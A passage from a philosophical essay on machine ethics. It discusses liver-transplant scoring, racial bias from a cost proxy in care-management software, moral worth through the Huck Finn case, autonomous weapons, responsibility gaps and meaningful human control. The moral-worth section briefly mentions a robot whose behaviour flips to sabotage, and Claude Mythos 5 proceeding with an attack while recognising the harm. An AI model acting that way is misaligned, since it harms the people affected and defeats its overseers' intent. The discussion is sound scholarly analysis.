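The younger patient loses out partly because young people tend to survive longer with a failing liver, so the formula calculates a smaller gain from a transplant. The score also leaves out everything after the fifth year, when almost all of her gain would come.

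*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) models how the score ranks patients of different ages. It notes that introducing the score redirected livers from younger patients to older ones. But death rates also became equal across the age range, and fewer people died after a short time on the list. Younger patients already waited longer under the old arrangements, but by 2023 agediscrimination.info was reporting that the gap had widened.

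Critics found that some people with cancer were at a disadvantage too. If patients with small tumours have usually received a liver before the tumours grew, the records contain few examples of what happens when such patients have to wait, so a score built from two forecasts could easily underestimate the danger. More generally, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) argued in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, published in *The Lancet*, that patients and clinicians should be able to understand the basis of a decision, which is difficult when 28 facts go into it.

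A machine with moral awareness might have noticed that a score meant to measure benefit ignored most of a young person's remaining life. But it would then have had to decide whether to save those closest to death, add as many years of life as possible, or give everyone a similar chance of growing old, and thoughtful people disagree about that. Counting a whole lifetime would help the patient of 30 but might leave many people in their sixties to die on the list. Recognising all of these considerations as moral reasons does not settle which should prevail.

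The people who designed the scheme also knew they were making a moral choice when they decided how to weigh need against benefit. The five-year limit is easier to mistake for a technical setting. Forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they go, so a statistician has a good reason to stop somewhere, and the effect on the young follows without anyone intending it. The designers could have found this effect before the launch with a simple test, by scoring pairs of imaginary patients who differed only in age. They could then have published the resulting ranks and asked doctors, patients and the public whether they accepted them.

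NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, has since sponsored a three-year study of fairness in access to liver transplants. According to the Health Research Authority's *Equity of access to liver transplantation in the UK (EquiLT-UK) v1*, the study examines how patients' social and demographic characteristics affect every stage, from getting on the list to the outcome of the operation. The organisation has also changed the rules for people whose chronic liver disease suddenly becomes critical. According to Royal Free London's *Survival against odds*, 70% of them used to die within 28 days, often before a suitable liver was found, and they now get priority. Neither step changes how the score accounts for age. The second shows that people can correct such a system without making it any more aware, because doctors saw that these patients were dying and wrote a rule to put them first.

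### Spending in place of sickness

In the liver scheme, people disagree about what the score should measure. An American case from the 2010s is simpler because almost everyone agreed on the aim. Hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes that give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and easier appointments. Places are limited, so many organisations used commercial software to find the patients with the greatest need. The software's makers had no direct measure of need, so they had it predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year.

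In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues examined one widely used program of this kind, using the records of about 6,100 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Patients with risk scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. Other patients above the 55th percentile were referred to their doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

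The program did not use race as an input, but Black patients had to be considerably sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the figure would have been 46.5% if the program had treated equally sick people alike.

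The gap arose because patients who need care don't always get it. Suppose two women both have diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease. One sees her specialists regularly, and her care costs $9,000 a year. The other can't get time off work, or has learned to distrust doctors, and her care costs $7,200. Software that predicts spending will rank the first woman higher, although the second probably needs a nurse's help more. Across the hospital, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

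The score predicted spending accurately for both groups, so someone who ran the usual check, comparing predicted costs with actual ones, would have found nothing wrong. Obermeyer's team found the problem by looking at things the program was not designed to predict, such as chronic illnesses, blood pressure and how well patients' diabetes was controlled.

The researchers also trained new models on similar data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. By the researchers' measure, Black patients had originally had 48,772 more active chronic conditions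 than white patients with the same scores, and the new target cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Within days of publication, New York State's insurance and health regulators wrote to the manufacturer's parent company, asking it to show that the program did not discriminate.

The new models did better because people had given them a better target, not because they had any more awareness of illness or injustice than the old one. A machine that recognised need as the reason for the programme might have objected to the original design. A current language model would probably do so if shown the plans, partly because the case is now famous. But plenty of people who could recognise need had designed, bought and used the software for years. They could all have said that a poor patient may spend little because she cannot get to a clinic, but this did not come up when it would have changed the target.

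### An error that looks like success

Each of these systems relies on a proxy, or stand-in, as LADYBIRD relies on colour and shape. Proxies are unavoidable, and most of them are right most of the time. Sick people usually cost more than healthy ones, and five more years of life is a benefit to anyone. But spending is a poor measure of need among people who have trouble getting care, and five-year survival is a poor measure of how long young people will live.

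A proxy can also go wrong over time, even if nobody changes the software. If a hospital that used spending to choose patients opened a free clinic in a poor district, spending there would rise and the score would improve. If the clinic later closed, the score would get worse.

Ordinary malfunctions are easier to catch than moral errors because they show up in the quantity a system is built to get right. When a car's planner mispredicts where a cyclist will go, the next measurement of the cyclist's position reveals the mistake. A system that ranks patients by predicted spending gets no such correction, because its spending predictions are mostly accurate. More data and computing power would improve those predictions, and so could make the system pass over the same people more reliably.

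Someone therefore has to compare the proxy with an independent measure of what it stands for, separately for each group in which the two might differ. That takes moral attention as well as statistics. Obermeyer's team compared Black and white patients because they had reason to suspect an injustice. The same software might also have underrated people who live hours from the nearest hospital, which a comparison by race alone would not have revealed. A machine without awareness can work well with such checks, but they catch only the failures that somebody has thought to look for.

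The people affected by a decision can also prompt its correction. A teacher in Haifa who was stuck at work until half past four could complain to the parent face to face at the door. Patients whose scores fell just below the threshold for a care programme had nobody to complain to, and most would never have known that software had ranked them.

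## If the decision is right, does it matter that the machine had no moral reason?

Suppose the checks work, and someone has replaced spending with a good measure of need, so the software now offers the nurse's help to the woman who needs it most. The software still doesn't represent anything about her as a moral reason. But she gets the same nurse and appointments that a doctor worried about her would have arranged, so it isn't obvious that anything is missing.

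Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices only because honesty is good for business, raises the same question about people. Nomy Arpaly (2002) points out in *Moral Worth* that Kant never denied that the shopkeeper does the right thing. His act lacks *moral worth*, the credit an agent deserves for acting rightly. Two people might give the same sum to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other because her accountant recommended it. Both gifts do the same good, but only the first donor deserves much praise. People who reject Kant's ethics can accept this. John Stuart Mill, who judged acts by their consequences, also thought that motives make a great difference to how we should judge the person.

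Arpaly argues that the shopkeeper would get no credit even if profit were a perfectly reliable guide to fairness. In a market where pursuing profit always led to fair dealing, his acting well would still be a kind of accident. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to be reading a great novel, though the scandal isn't what makes it good. If she is right, greater accuracy alone could not earn a machine moral credit.

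### Huck and the slave hunters

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is travelling by raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes, like everyone he knows, that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner. He paddles off to turn Jim in, but when he meets two slave hunters he can't get the words out. He tells them that the man on the raft is white, then tricks them into believing it is his father, sick with smallpox. Afterwards he feels that he has been weak and done wrong.

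For Arpaly, whether Huck deserves credit depends on what stopped him from betraying Jim. If it was a reflex, like the human fondness for animals with big eyes, then he did not act for a reason at all, and Jim was simply lucky. On the reading she prefers, Huck has come to see Jim as a person much like himself through talking and living with him, and has even apologised to him, which was unthinkable in that society. Huck never concludes that he is doing right, but he refrains from betraying Jim because Jim is a person, which is also why betraying him would be wrong.

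Wanting to do right is not enough for moral credit either. Arpaly imagines Ron, an extremist who believes that it is wrong to kill Jews but not wrong to kill people in general. He would like to kill Tamara but refrains only because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. Ron is right not to kill her, but his reason has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong.

How much credit a person deserves also depends on how deep their concern is. According to Arpaly, Joseph Goebbels had frequent attacks of compassion for the Nazis' victims, which he put down to fatigue and easily overcame. If he had been too tired one evening to resist his compassion and had let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany, his reason might have been the same as Huck's, but such shallow concern would have earned him hardly any credit.

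### Does credit require knowing what is right?

Markovits (2010), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, defends a view close to Arpaly's, that an act has moral worth when the reasons that motivate it are the reasons that make it right. Markovits thinks this causes trouble for utilitarianism. If a rescue is right because it increases total happiness, then a man who jumps into a canal thinking only of the drowning child acts for a different reason and would seem to deserve no credit. The Munich planner's goal of minimising overall risk is closer to the utilitarian's reason than the man's concern for the child is, but nobody would admire the planner for that.

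According to *From duty for the right reasons*, a right act has moral worth if its motive makes it no accident that the act is right. Both sides in this debate could accept that definition, but they disagree about what rules out an accident. Paulina Sliwa thinks the agent must be moved by concern to do what is right and by knowledge that this act is right. Ron fails her test because his belief about Tamara, though true, rests on a false principle and so isn't knowledge. Huck, as Arpaly describes him, also fails the test.

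Zoë Johnson King, a philosopher at Harvard, also denies that Huck's act would have moral worth. According to Holton's *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, she argues that people do a thing by accident if they have no idea that they are doing it. For example, a woman might buy a pint of milk on purpose but become the shop's millionth customer by accident. In the same way, Huck would be protecting Jim on purpose but doing the right thing by accident.

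Holton uses cycling as a counterexample to Johnson King's principle. To turn left without skidding, a cyclist has to lean left, and normally does this by briefly turning the handlebars to the right. Children learn this without noticing, and most adults don't know they do it. But they don't do it by accident, because they have learned it and do it reliably when they need to. So the principle is too strong, although Holton doesn't think a reflex is a good model for a boy who agonises over what to do.

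Holton also doubts that Twain's Huck is the boy Arpaly describes. When Twain read the episode aloud on tour in the 1890s, he added a line in which Huck can't tell "whether I was doing right or doing wrong". That makes Huck confused rather than convinced that he is doing wrong. Holton calls what Arpaly describes *moral blindsight*, after the medical condition in which people respond to things they are apparently unaware of seeing. He accepts that it may be possible but expects it to be rare, because people like to think well of themselves and so tend to notice their good motives. Sympathy for someone also usually brings with it the belief that one ought to help.

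Johnson King's later view is more favorable to Huck. In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2025), she says that people deserve praise both for what they care about and for what they try to do about it, with "extra credit" when they deliberately do good as a result. Arpaly's Huck would presumably earn credit for caring about Jim, but not the extra credit. That seems fairer than giving him full credit or none, and Arpaly grants that he would be a better person if his moral convictions were not so appalling.

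### Could a machine be in Huck's position?

LADYBIRD resembles Arpaly's Huck in one respect, since both do the right thing without believing it is right. The table compares LADYBIRD with the human cases.

| | Moved by what makes the act right? | Believes the act is right? | Credit on Arpaly's view | Credit on Sliwa's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | No, by profit | Perhaps, but doesn't act on it | No | No |
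| Ron | No, by Tamara's ethnicity | Yes | No | No |
| Huck, as Arpaly reads him | Yes, by Jim's being a person | No | Yes | No |
| LADYBIRD | No, it responds to colour and shape | No | No | No |

On Arpaly's view, then, LADYBIRD's problem is that it lacks concern for the beetle. The problem is not its lack of a belief about rightness, because Huck lacks one too. Arpaly takes concern to be a kind of desire and gives three rough signs of it: what people feel, what they notice and how much it takes to stop them. A machine can show the last two. The students' lawnmower checks for hedgehogs, and the rescue robot that Dennis and colleagues designed will put itself in any danger if that makes a human safer.

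These signs can mislead. Arpaly describes Steve, a teacher who has not missed a class in 26 years. He seems devoted to his students until we learn that he would have been just as punctual if he had managed children in an unsafe fireworks factory. Vanderelst and Winfield's robot assistant might also have seemed devoted, until a minus sign changed its behavior from helping to sabotage.

A language model is harder to classify. Suppose a heater company uses one to answer customers, and its training has led it to state consistently that revealing a product's faults is disloyal and wrong. When a customer mentions a smell of burning, the model tells her to unplug the heater at once, then writes in its log that it acted wrongly. This looks like Huck's behaviour. But the model might have given this advice only because advice to unplug things usually follows a mention of burning in its training text,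 and not because she was in danger.

Researchers could investigate by describing the danger in unfamiliar words, putting the heater in an empty scrapyard where it could hurt nobody, or pressing the model harder to keep quiet. If its warnings depended on whether someone was in danger and persisted under considerable pressure, that would be some evidence of concern. Véliz and Semler disagree about whether concern must also be felt. In the replays of its attack, Claude Mythos 5 could give the right answer about the harm and still go ahead, which is the reverse of Huck's pattern.

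Holton's reasons for expecting moral blindsight to be rare are about people. A machine might have no wish to think well of itself, and engineers can train what it says about ethics separately from what it does. If concern can exist without the matching moral belief, that combination might be easier to find in a machine than in a person, although nobody has shown that any machine has it.

### The soldier who feels no reason not to kill

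Weapons make the absence of moral reasons more troubling. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued that nobody could reduce moral judgement to instructions for an autonomous weapon. They also objected that the weapon would not be acting for the right reasons, even if it always attacked the targets a good soldier would choose. Philosophical Disquisitions explains this second objection by separating three kinds of mistake. A weapon makes an *empirical* mistake if it takes a shovel for a rifle, a *practical* mistake if it fires too late, and a *moral* mistake if it doesn't use the right moral judgements to guide its actions. Purves and colleagues accept that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than soldiers, but their objection concerns moral mistakes.

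Purves and colleagues support this with two imaginary soldiers. One is a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. He enlists because his country is fighting a just war against an army drawn mostly from that group, and he kills only people whom the rules of war allow him to kill. The other is a sociopath who also follows the rules. He hates nobody, but he doesn't see the fact that an action would hurt someone as a reason against it. Purves and colleagues think that if an army had an equally effective soldier with an ordinary moral outlook, it would have a strong reason to send that soldier instead. An autonomous weapon is at best like the sociopath, so the army has the same reason not to send it.

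Armies contain some sociopaths because recruiters can't always identify them. But Purves and colleagues see a difference between failing to keep a few out and deciding, as national policy, to fight wars with large numbers of them. They also recall Bernard Williams's story of a traveller who can save the rest of a group of villagers by shooting one of them. Williams thought that shooting was probably right, but it troubled him that utilitarianism made the answer look obvious, which is also how it would look to a sociopath.

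The argument made by Purves and colleagues implies a moral objection to smart landmines that doesn't apply to ordinary ones. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it, while a smart mine that could tell a soldier from a child would choose whom to kill, and would do so without the right reasons. Purves and colleagues accept this awkward consequence, and add that the smart mine might still be the better weapon because it would spare civilians.

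They can say both things because they regard the objection as a *pro tanto* reason, one that always counts but that other reasons can outweigh. (A promise to meet a friend for lunch still counts when a neighbour needs driving to hospital, but the drive matters more.) They do not call for an absolute ban and would accept autonomous weapons that were significantly better, morally, than human soldiers.

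It therefore matters how strong the objection is. In Danaher's comparison of a soldier who has sound judgement with a more accurate machine that has none, sending the soldier would mean 15 more wrong targets over 100 attacks. Anyone who still prefers the soldier has to think that his having the right reasons justifies those extra mistakes, and most people would surely disagree. The objection is more persuasive when the two perform about equally well.

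Driverless cars further challenge this objection, because they also have no moral reasons, yet many people welcome them. Purves and colleagues cite Google's early test cars, which by 2014 had reportedly driven 700,000 miles without an accident, a distance over which a human driver could have expected about 2.5. They attribute this benefit to the cars making fewer empirical and practical mistakes. Their objection still applies when a car has to choose which of two people to hit, but that seldom happens, whereas a weapon selects someone to attack every time it is used. The car and the weapon also differ in the benefits that could outweigh the objection.

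### Would the people in danger mind?

A villager caught between two armies might not care about anyone's reasons, and would probably rather face whichever attacker picks fewer wrong targets. But sometimes the result a person wants depends on the reason behind it. If a hospital's mistake kills her husband, she may want an apology from someone who is sorry, and a perfectly worded letter from a machine would not be one. The reason matters in that case because an apology is supposed to express regret, whereas stopping for a pedestrian is not supposed to express anything.

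People mind being treated with contempt, which is partly why the racist soldier is so disturbing. A machine has no contempt for anyone, so his case lends little support to the objection. The sociopath is more like a machine, but he may make us uneasy because we have heard of real sociopaths and wonder what he might do to a prisoner when nobody is watching. Holton warns that when a fictional case departs from reality, we may react to the nearest real case instead. Purves and colleagues stipulate that their sociopath follows the rules, but it is hard to believe that while judging him.

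Another reply is that motives matter less when people act in an official role. A registrar who thinks a couple ill-suited can still marry them perfectly well. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh argues that deploying a robot is ethically not very different from sending a soldier into battle, a police officer on patrol or a lawyer into a trial, since in each case we delegate a task to an agent we don't directly control. Purves and colleagues answer that we still care about a police officer's intentions when the officer is on duty. We do, but largely because police officers have a lot of discretion and a bad motive will affect how they use it. A registrar has very little, so the claim that motives matter less is strongest where the rules leave little discretion.

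The most radical reply is that a weapon is a tool, like a rifle, and tools need no motives. Purves and colleagues would say that an autonomous weapon, unlike a rifle, chooses its target. Yet an artillery crew often doesn't know who will be standing where the shell lands, and people don't usually conclude that the crew acted without a reason. If a commander's reason for an attack covers everyone the weapon could select, it is hard to see what a further reason inside the weapon would add. If the weapon selects someone whom no person had any reason to attack, that is a serious failure, but there are ways to prevent it besides giving the weapon a motive.

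Purves and colleagues come close to the same thought when they discuss driverless cars. They acknowledge that asking what a car should do may sound as confused as asking what an avalanche should do, and that it may be more precise to ask what the car's programmers should have designed it to do. The programmers can have good or bad reasons.

Some critics want more from a soldier than the right reason. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) describes the claim that a decision to kill requires a combatant who can suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice. Heller challenges objections that depend on a weapon not being human. This objection seems to value the soldier's suffering for its own sake. If suffering made soldiers more careful about whom they killed, the benefit could be measured in lives, and a more careful machine could match it.

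Purves and colleagues also mention a "merit gap", in which an autonomous weapon does something admirable but there might be nobody to praise for it. They find this much less worrying than having nobody to blame. Their reaction is sensible, and it suggests that people affected by a machine's right decisions are generally no worse off because those decisions lack moral worth.

### If machines manage without a conscience

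The philosopher Anthony Beavers sees a different danger in machines that behave well. If they behaved as well as good people do, but without conscience or guilt, conscience might look like just one way of producing moral behaviour, as flapping is just one way of flying. Beavers calls the resulting view *ethical nihilism*, the idea that morality doesn't need any inner force that restrains people and makes them care whether they act well.

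Conscience is "inessential to ethics" if that means only that right acts can occur without it. The shopkeeper charges the right price without consulting his conscience, and well-behaved machines would add more examples. It does not follow that such acts have moral worth, since none of the accounts above gives credit for right behaviour alone.

It also doesn't follow that people could manage without a conscience. A vacuum cleaner has no grudges to restrain, but people do. In a comic story by Twain that Holton discusses, a man kills his conscience and, over the next two weeks, murders 38 people to settle old grudges.

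Conscience may also be less central to morality than Beavers's worry assumes. Holton contrasts the idea of conscience as a source of moral knowledge with the idea of it as a monitor, which checks a person's conduct against a code they got from somewhere else that may be a bad one. Huck's conscience troubled him for protecting Jim, and would also have troubled him for betraying Jim. Mill thought that training could turn conscience in almost any direction. Winfield's consequence engine already does a little of what a monitor does, because it checks each possible move against a ranking of harms before the robot acts.

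If conscience is only a monitor, a machine that managed without one would not show that caring about people is optional. Huck kept Jim free out of concern for him, not out of conscience. The machines that behave well also depend on someone's concern, even if they have none themselves. Bendel cared about ladybirds, and Obermeyer's team about sick patients who were not getting help.

Ethical nihilism does not follow from the success of moral machines, but people who lived among them might come to believe it anyway. They would then have less reason to look for the next group of patients the software passes over.

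## Which ethical decisions may be delegated, and who answers for them?

A patient whom the software passes over may want to know who is to blame. Sometimes it is a careless programmer. But if the software learned its rule from data, and everybody who built, bought and used it did their job properly, it might be unfair to blame any of them. Philosophers use the term *responsibility gap* for cases where a machine's decision does harm and no person can fairly answer for it.

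### The lift that learns

The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and could choose differently. With an ordinary product, the instructions determine who has control. A man who lights a candle in the usual way and burns down his house is responsible, because everyone knows candles can start fires, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no buyer could expect that.

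A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift in an office tower that adapts to the traffic by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, which costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The manufacturer also could not have promised a lift that never makes mistakes, because learning by trial and error requires some. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to deserve the blame. He also thinks it unrealistic to expect people to give up such machines, so he expects more and more harms for which nobody can be held responsible under traditional ideas of responsibility.

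Robert Sparrow, who later invented Adam and his app, made a similar argument about war in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Nobody programmed it to do that, could have foreseen it, or controlled the weapon after launch. Blaming the programmers or the commander would be unfair, and punishing the weapon would make no sense. Sparrow believes a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths it causes, so he treats this gap in responsibility as a reason not to use the weapon at all.

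Both arguments infer too quickly that nobody is responsible for a particular decision because nobody could have predicted it. Matthias's lift is meant to minimise overall waiting time. Suppose it can either make 100 people wait 50 seconds each, or make 99 wait 30 seconds and one wait 30 minutes. The average wait is 50 seconds in the first case and about 48 in the second, so a lift that minimises the average will make one person wait 30 minutes. The manufacturer couldn't have known that this person would be the executive, but an engineer who had thought about averages could have foreseen that someone would wait that long, and could have set a limit of five minutes.

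In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he sets this aside as a different point, though it seems to be most of the point. *Making Moral Machines* borrows a comparison with dog owners, who can be responsible for what their dogs do without having full control over them. An owner who lets an aggressive dog loose in a park can be responsible when it bites a child, even without foreseeing which child it would bite.

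The reply is weaker when no one could have foreseen even the kind of harm. Such cases may exist, but most of Matthias's examples are not like this. In one, a robot pet learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and then knocks over a small child. A careful toymaker would have foreseen that the pet might knock over a child.

### Too many hands

Blame can also be hard to assign when many people each did something slightly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Several failures combined, though each might have been harmless without the others. The software had errors, the testing was inadequate, the manufacturer exaggerated the machine's reliability, and the follow-up of accident reports was poor. One operator had learned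 to ignore cryptic error messages because she had seen so many, most of them irrelevant to patient safety.

The Therac-25 case is an example of the *problem of many hands*. It has little to do with Matthias's argument, because the machine did not learn and followed its program throughout. Some philosophers think that most harms from AI also leave too many responsible people instead of none, though that is little comfort to a victim if each of those people can blame the others.

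Paying the victim is the easiest part to arrange. Formosa and Ryan cite a proposal for a compulsory tax or insurance policy for everyone who uses a self-driving car, which would cover the injured without proof of fault. But people often want more than money, and insurance closes none of the four responsibility gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish: nobody may deserve blame, nobody may be able to explain the decision to the people it affected, officials may be unable to explain it to the public, and nobody may have felt obliged to prevent the harm.

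Matthias has come to see the problem as partly one of power. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he said closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. If he is right, a clear theory of who is responsible will not help much unless somebody can enforce it.

### Control without a hand on the switch

Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularized the demand for *meaningful human control* but did not define it exactly. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions for it, which they call tracking and tracing. They reject the obvious interpretation, that a person must approve each decision, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on approves every decision without controlling anything.

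Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use "tracking" in a different sense from the one in which LADYBIRD tracks ladybirds. LADYBIRD's decisions vary with ladybirds, whether or not anybody cares about ladybirds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system's behaviour to vary with the *moral reasons of the relevant people*, such as its designers, its users or the legislators who regulate it, and with the facts that bear on those reasons.

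They illustrate the condition with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It did very well, but someone who examined how it worked found that it was detecting snow, because most of the wolves had been standing in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The software that chose patients for extra care had the same fault, since it responded to spending instead of sickness.

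*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. The driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we trace his responsibility back to his earlier choice to drink.

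The same person has to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know precisely what its limits are but assume that moral decisions are the commander's responsibility. The commander accepts that responsibility but has had little training and overestimates what the weapon can do. Although nobody meant any harm, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this is a real responsibility gap. People can close it before anything goes wrong by training the commander or withholding the weapon. The training could be extensive, because the list that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote from a former war-crimes prosecutor says a general would need to assess, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the laws of war in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could take over its software.

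Neither condition requires the machine to be aware of anything. LADYBIRD probably meets both, since it responds to Bendel's reason for sparing beetles, and Bendel understands its limits and has published them. But the account does require some person connected to the machine to have moral understanding. On this account, therefore, a whole system, people included, could not make moral decisions if nobody in it were aware that they were moral.

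Meaningful human control also doesn't make a decision a good one, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge. A commander who knows that a weapon can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, but uses it in an illegal attack to gain a military advantage, still has meaningful control over it. Their account helps identify who must answer for a decision, but not which decisions people should delegate.

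### Safe machines or moral machines?

Some philosophers think that machines should never be given moral decisions to make. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt the frail people around it, so it needs training to behave safely, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Similarly, a program called Corti listens to emergency calls and warns the operator if the caller's breathing and speech suggest a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but the operator still decides what to do.

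Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that people should make a dangerous machine safe or limit where they use it. A sensor can stop a lift door from crushing someone, so the door doesn't need to reason about ethics. AlphaGo's moves surprise even its makers, but this worries nobody because it can only play Go. Supporters of moral machines say that robots need ethics because their behaviour is becoming unpredictable, and also that ethics will make the public trust them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins see a tension between these claims, since it is odd to offer a machine's unpredictability as a reason to trust it. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics, but not on research.

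Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster should just be safe. But they describe three situations in which safety is not enough:

- *Doing nothing would allow harm.* A safe robot won't knock anyone into a river, but it won't pull anyone out either.
- *One person's safety conflicts with another's.* A robot nurse may have less medicine than its patients need.
- *Safety conflicts with something else that matters.* A patient may refuse a drug that would be good for him.

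Even in these situations, they would let the machine decide only when referring the matter to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. Their main example is a car about to crash.

Robbins has suggested elsewhere that designers should "envelop" such machines. A dishwasher can be simple because it works inside a closed box, whereas a humanoid robot washing up at the sink might hit someone with a pan. Self-driving cars would need their own zones, without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan reply that this could lead to more deaths, because everybody outside the zones would still be exposed to human drivers, whom Formosa and Ryan expect to be more dangerous than self-driving cars. A car could also break down inside a zone, or an animal could get in, and the other cars would again have to choose whom to endanger.

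The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Formosa and Ryan set a low standard for a moral machine. They think engineers could already build a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and, if it can't avoid a crash, swerves towards the smaller number because that maximises happiness. They consider this car a simple moral machine and say it represents ethics explicitly. But if it only compares two numbers, it recognises no more than the Munich planner does, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins could call it a safety system with a debatable priority built in.

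People still disagree about who should set the priorities. Doctors can agree on a triage rule in advance, and the robot nurse can apply it. The three situations show that some machines need a rule for cases of conflict, but not that a machine should work out the rule for itself.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use an example to show how hard it is to build a machine that prevents immoral use. A woman has been drinking at home when her partner becomes violent. She runs to her car, but it detects alcohol on her breath and won't start, so a rigid rule leaves her in danger. Formosa and Ryan reply that a simple breath test does make this mistake, but that a machine able to consider her reasons might do better. It might, but it would have to rely on her account, and a drunk man in a hurry could tell it the same story. An emergency override that records its own use would also let her escape, and she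 could explain herself to a person the next day.

Misselhorn ends her survey of the debate with three guidelines. Moral machines should promote people's autonomy and not interfere with it, artificial systems should not decide whether people live or die, and people must always take responsibility "in a substantial sense". She therefore opposes killer robots and is wary of self-driving cars, because a car can optimise the outcome of accidents only if someone has decided beforehand who gets hurt. She is more hopeful about a home-care system that learns how much its user values privacy compared with safety and then acts on those priorities.

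The guideline about life and death seems too broad. Taken literally, it would forbid ranking patients automatically for liver transplants and ban self-driving cars even if they killed far fewer people than human drivers. The guideline about responsibility is easier to defend but hard to satisfy. Misselhorn doubts that people can watch a reliable machine for hours and then step in within seconds. She also asks how they could rationally question its decisions if all their information comes from the machine.

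Even people with independent information may not object to a mistaken decision. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the crews of two other warships nearby had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Neither crew disputed the *Vincennes*' identification, because their captains assumed that its sophisticated Aegis defence system gave it better information than they had.

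### What delegation might do to people

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, has warned of *moral deskilling*, in which moral skills tend to fade because people stop practising them. Aristotle thought that people acquire moral understanding by practice. A woman who looks after her father learns to tell whether he is refusing lunch because he is full, ashamed of his shaking hands or too sad to eat. If a robot takes over his meals, she may never learn this, and she may be worse at noticing such things in other people.

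Formosa and Ryan take the worry about moral deskilling seriously, especially in care work, but deny that it is a reason never to build moral machines. They argue that a single machine in a laboratory would not deskill anyone, and that even if such machines were common, people could still practise moral judgement with their friends, in their own life choices, and through novels and video games. They also think that if machines did become better at some moral decisions, it would be perverse for people to keep making worse ones just for practice.

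That last reply leaves out that people need the skill to notice when a machine's proxy for what matters has gone wrong, as Obermeyer's team did with spending. If they lose it, the machine's decisions could get worse without anyone realising, and there would be no good reason to keep calling them better.

There is little direct evidence on whether people lose moral skill when a machine takes over ethical decisions. Neither van Wynsberghe and Robbins nor Formosa and Ryan cite a measurement of anyone's moral skill before and after such a change, and Formosa and Ryan draw a comparison with weavers who lost their craft to the loom. In the *Vincennes* case, people deferred to a machine, but this doesn't show that they had forgotten how to judge for themselves. A direct test would compare care homes with and without robots and measure, after a year, how well the staff in each recognised a resident's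 distress.

In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law’s Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, van Grunsven (2026) raises a related worry about courts. It concerns our ability to see another person as someone with a rich inner life who matters. Most of us do this without effort, as when a parent feels a child shivering and fetches a blanket, but we do it more readily for some people than for others. Non-autistic people, for example, have often dismissed autistic people's gestures as meaningless. Van Grunsven uses "moral perceptual progress" to mean learning to see such people properly.

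She argues that modern law, at its best, helps people to make this progress. Disability and civil rights laws bring people into workplaces and public spaces where others have to deal with them as equals. A hearing makes a judge look at one particular defendant with a complicated life. Van Grunsven thinks that automated adjudication would weaken the law's influence in four ways:

- Judges and defendants would meet in person less often.
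- Law schools would spend time on how the software works that they could have spent on learning to see a case well.
- Legislators would favour rules that a computer can apply, and so write laws about things it can count.
- People whom the law overlooks would have less reason to protest or sue, because they would not expect the system to respond.

Judges mature, change their minds and retire, and their successors see some things differently. Software trained on past rulings repeats the outlook of those rulings until somebody decides to update it, and people might disagree about how to do so.

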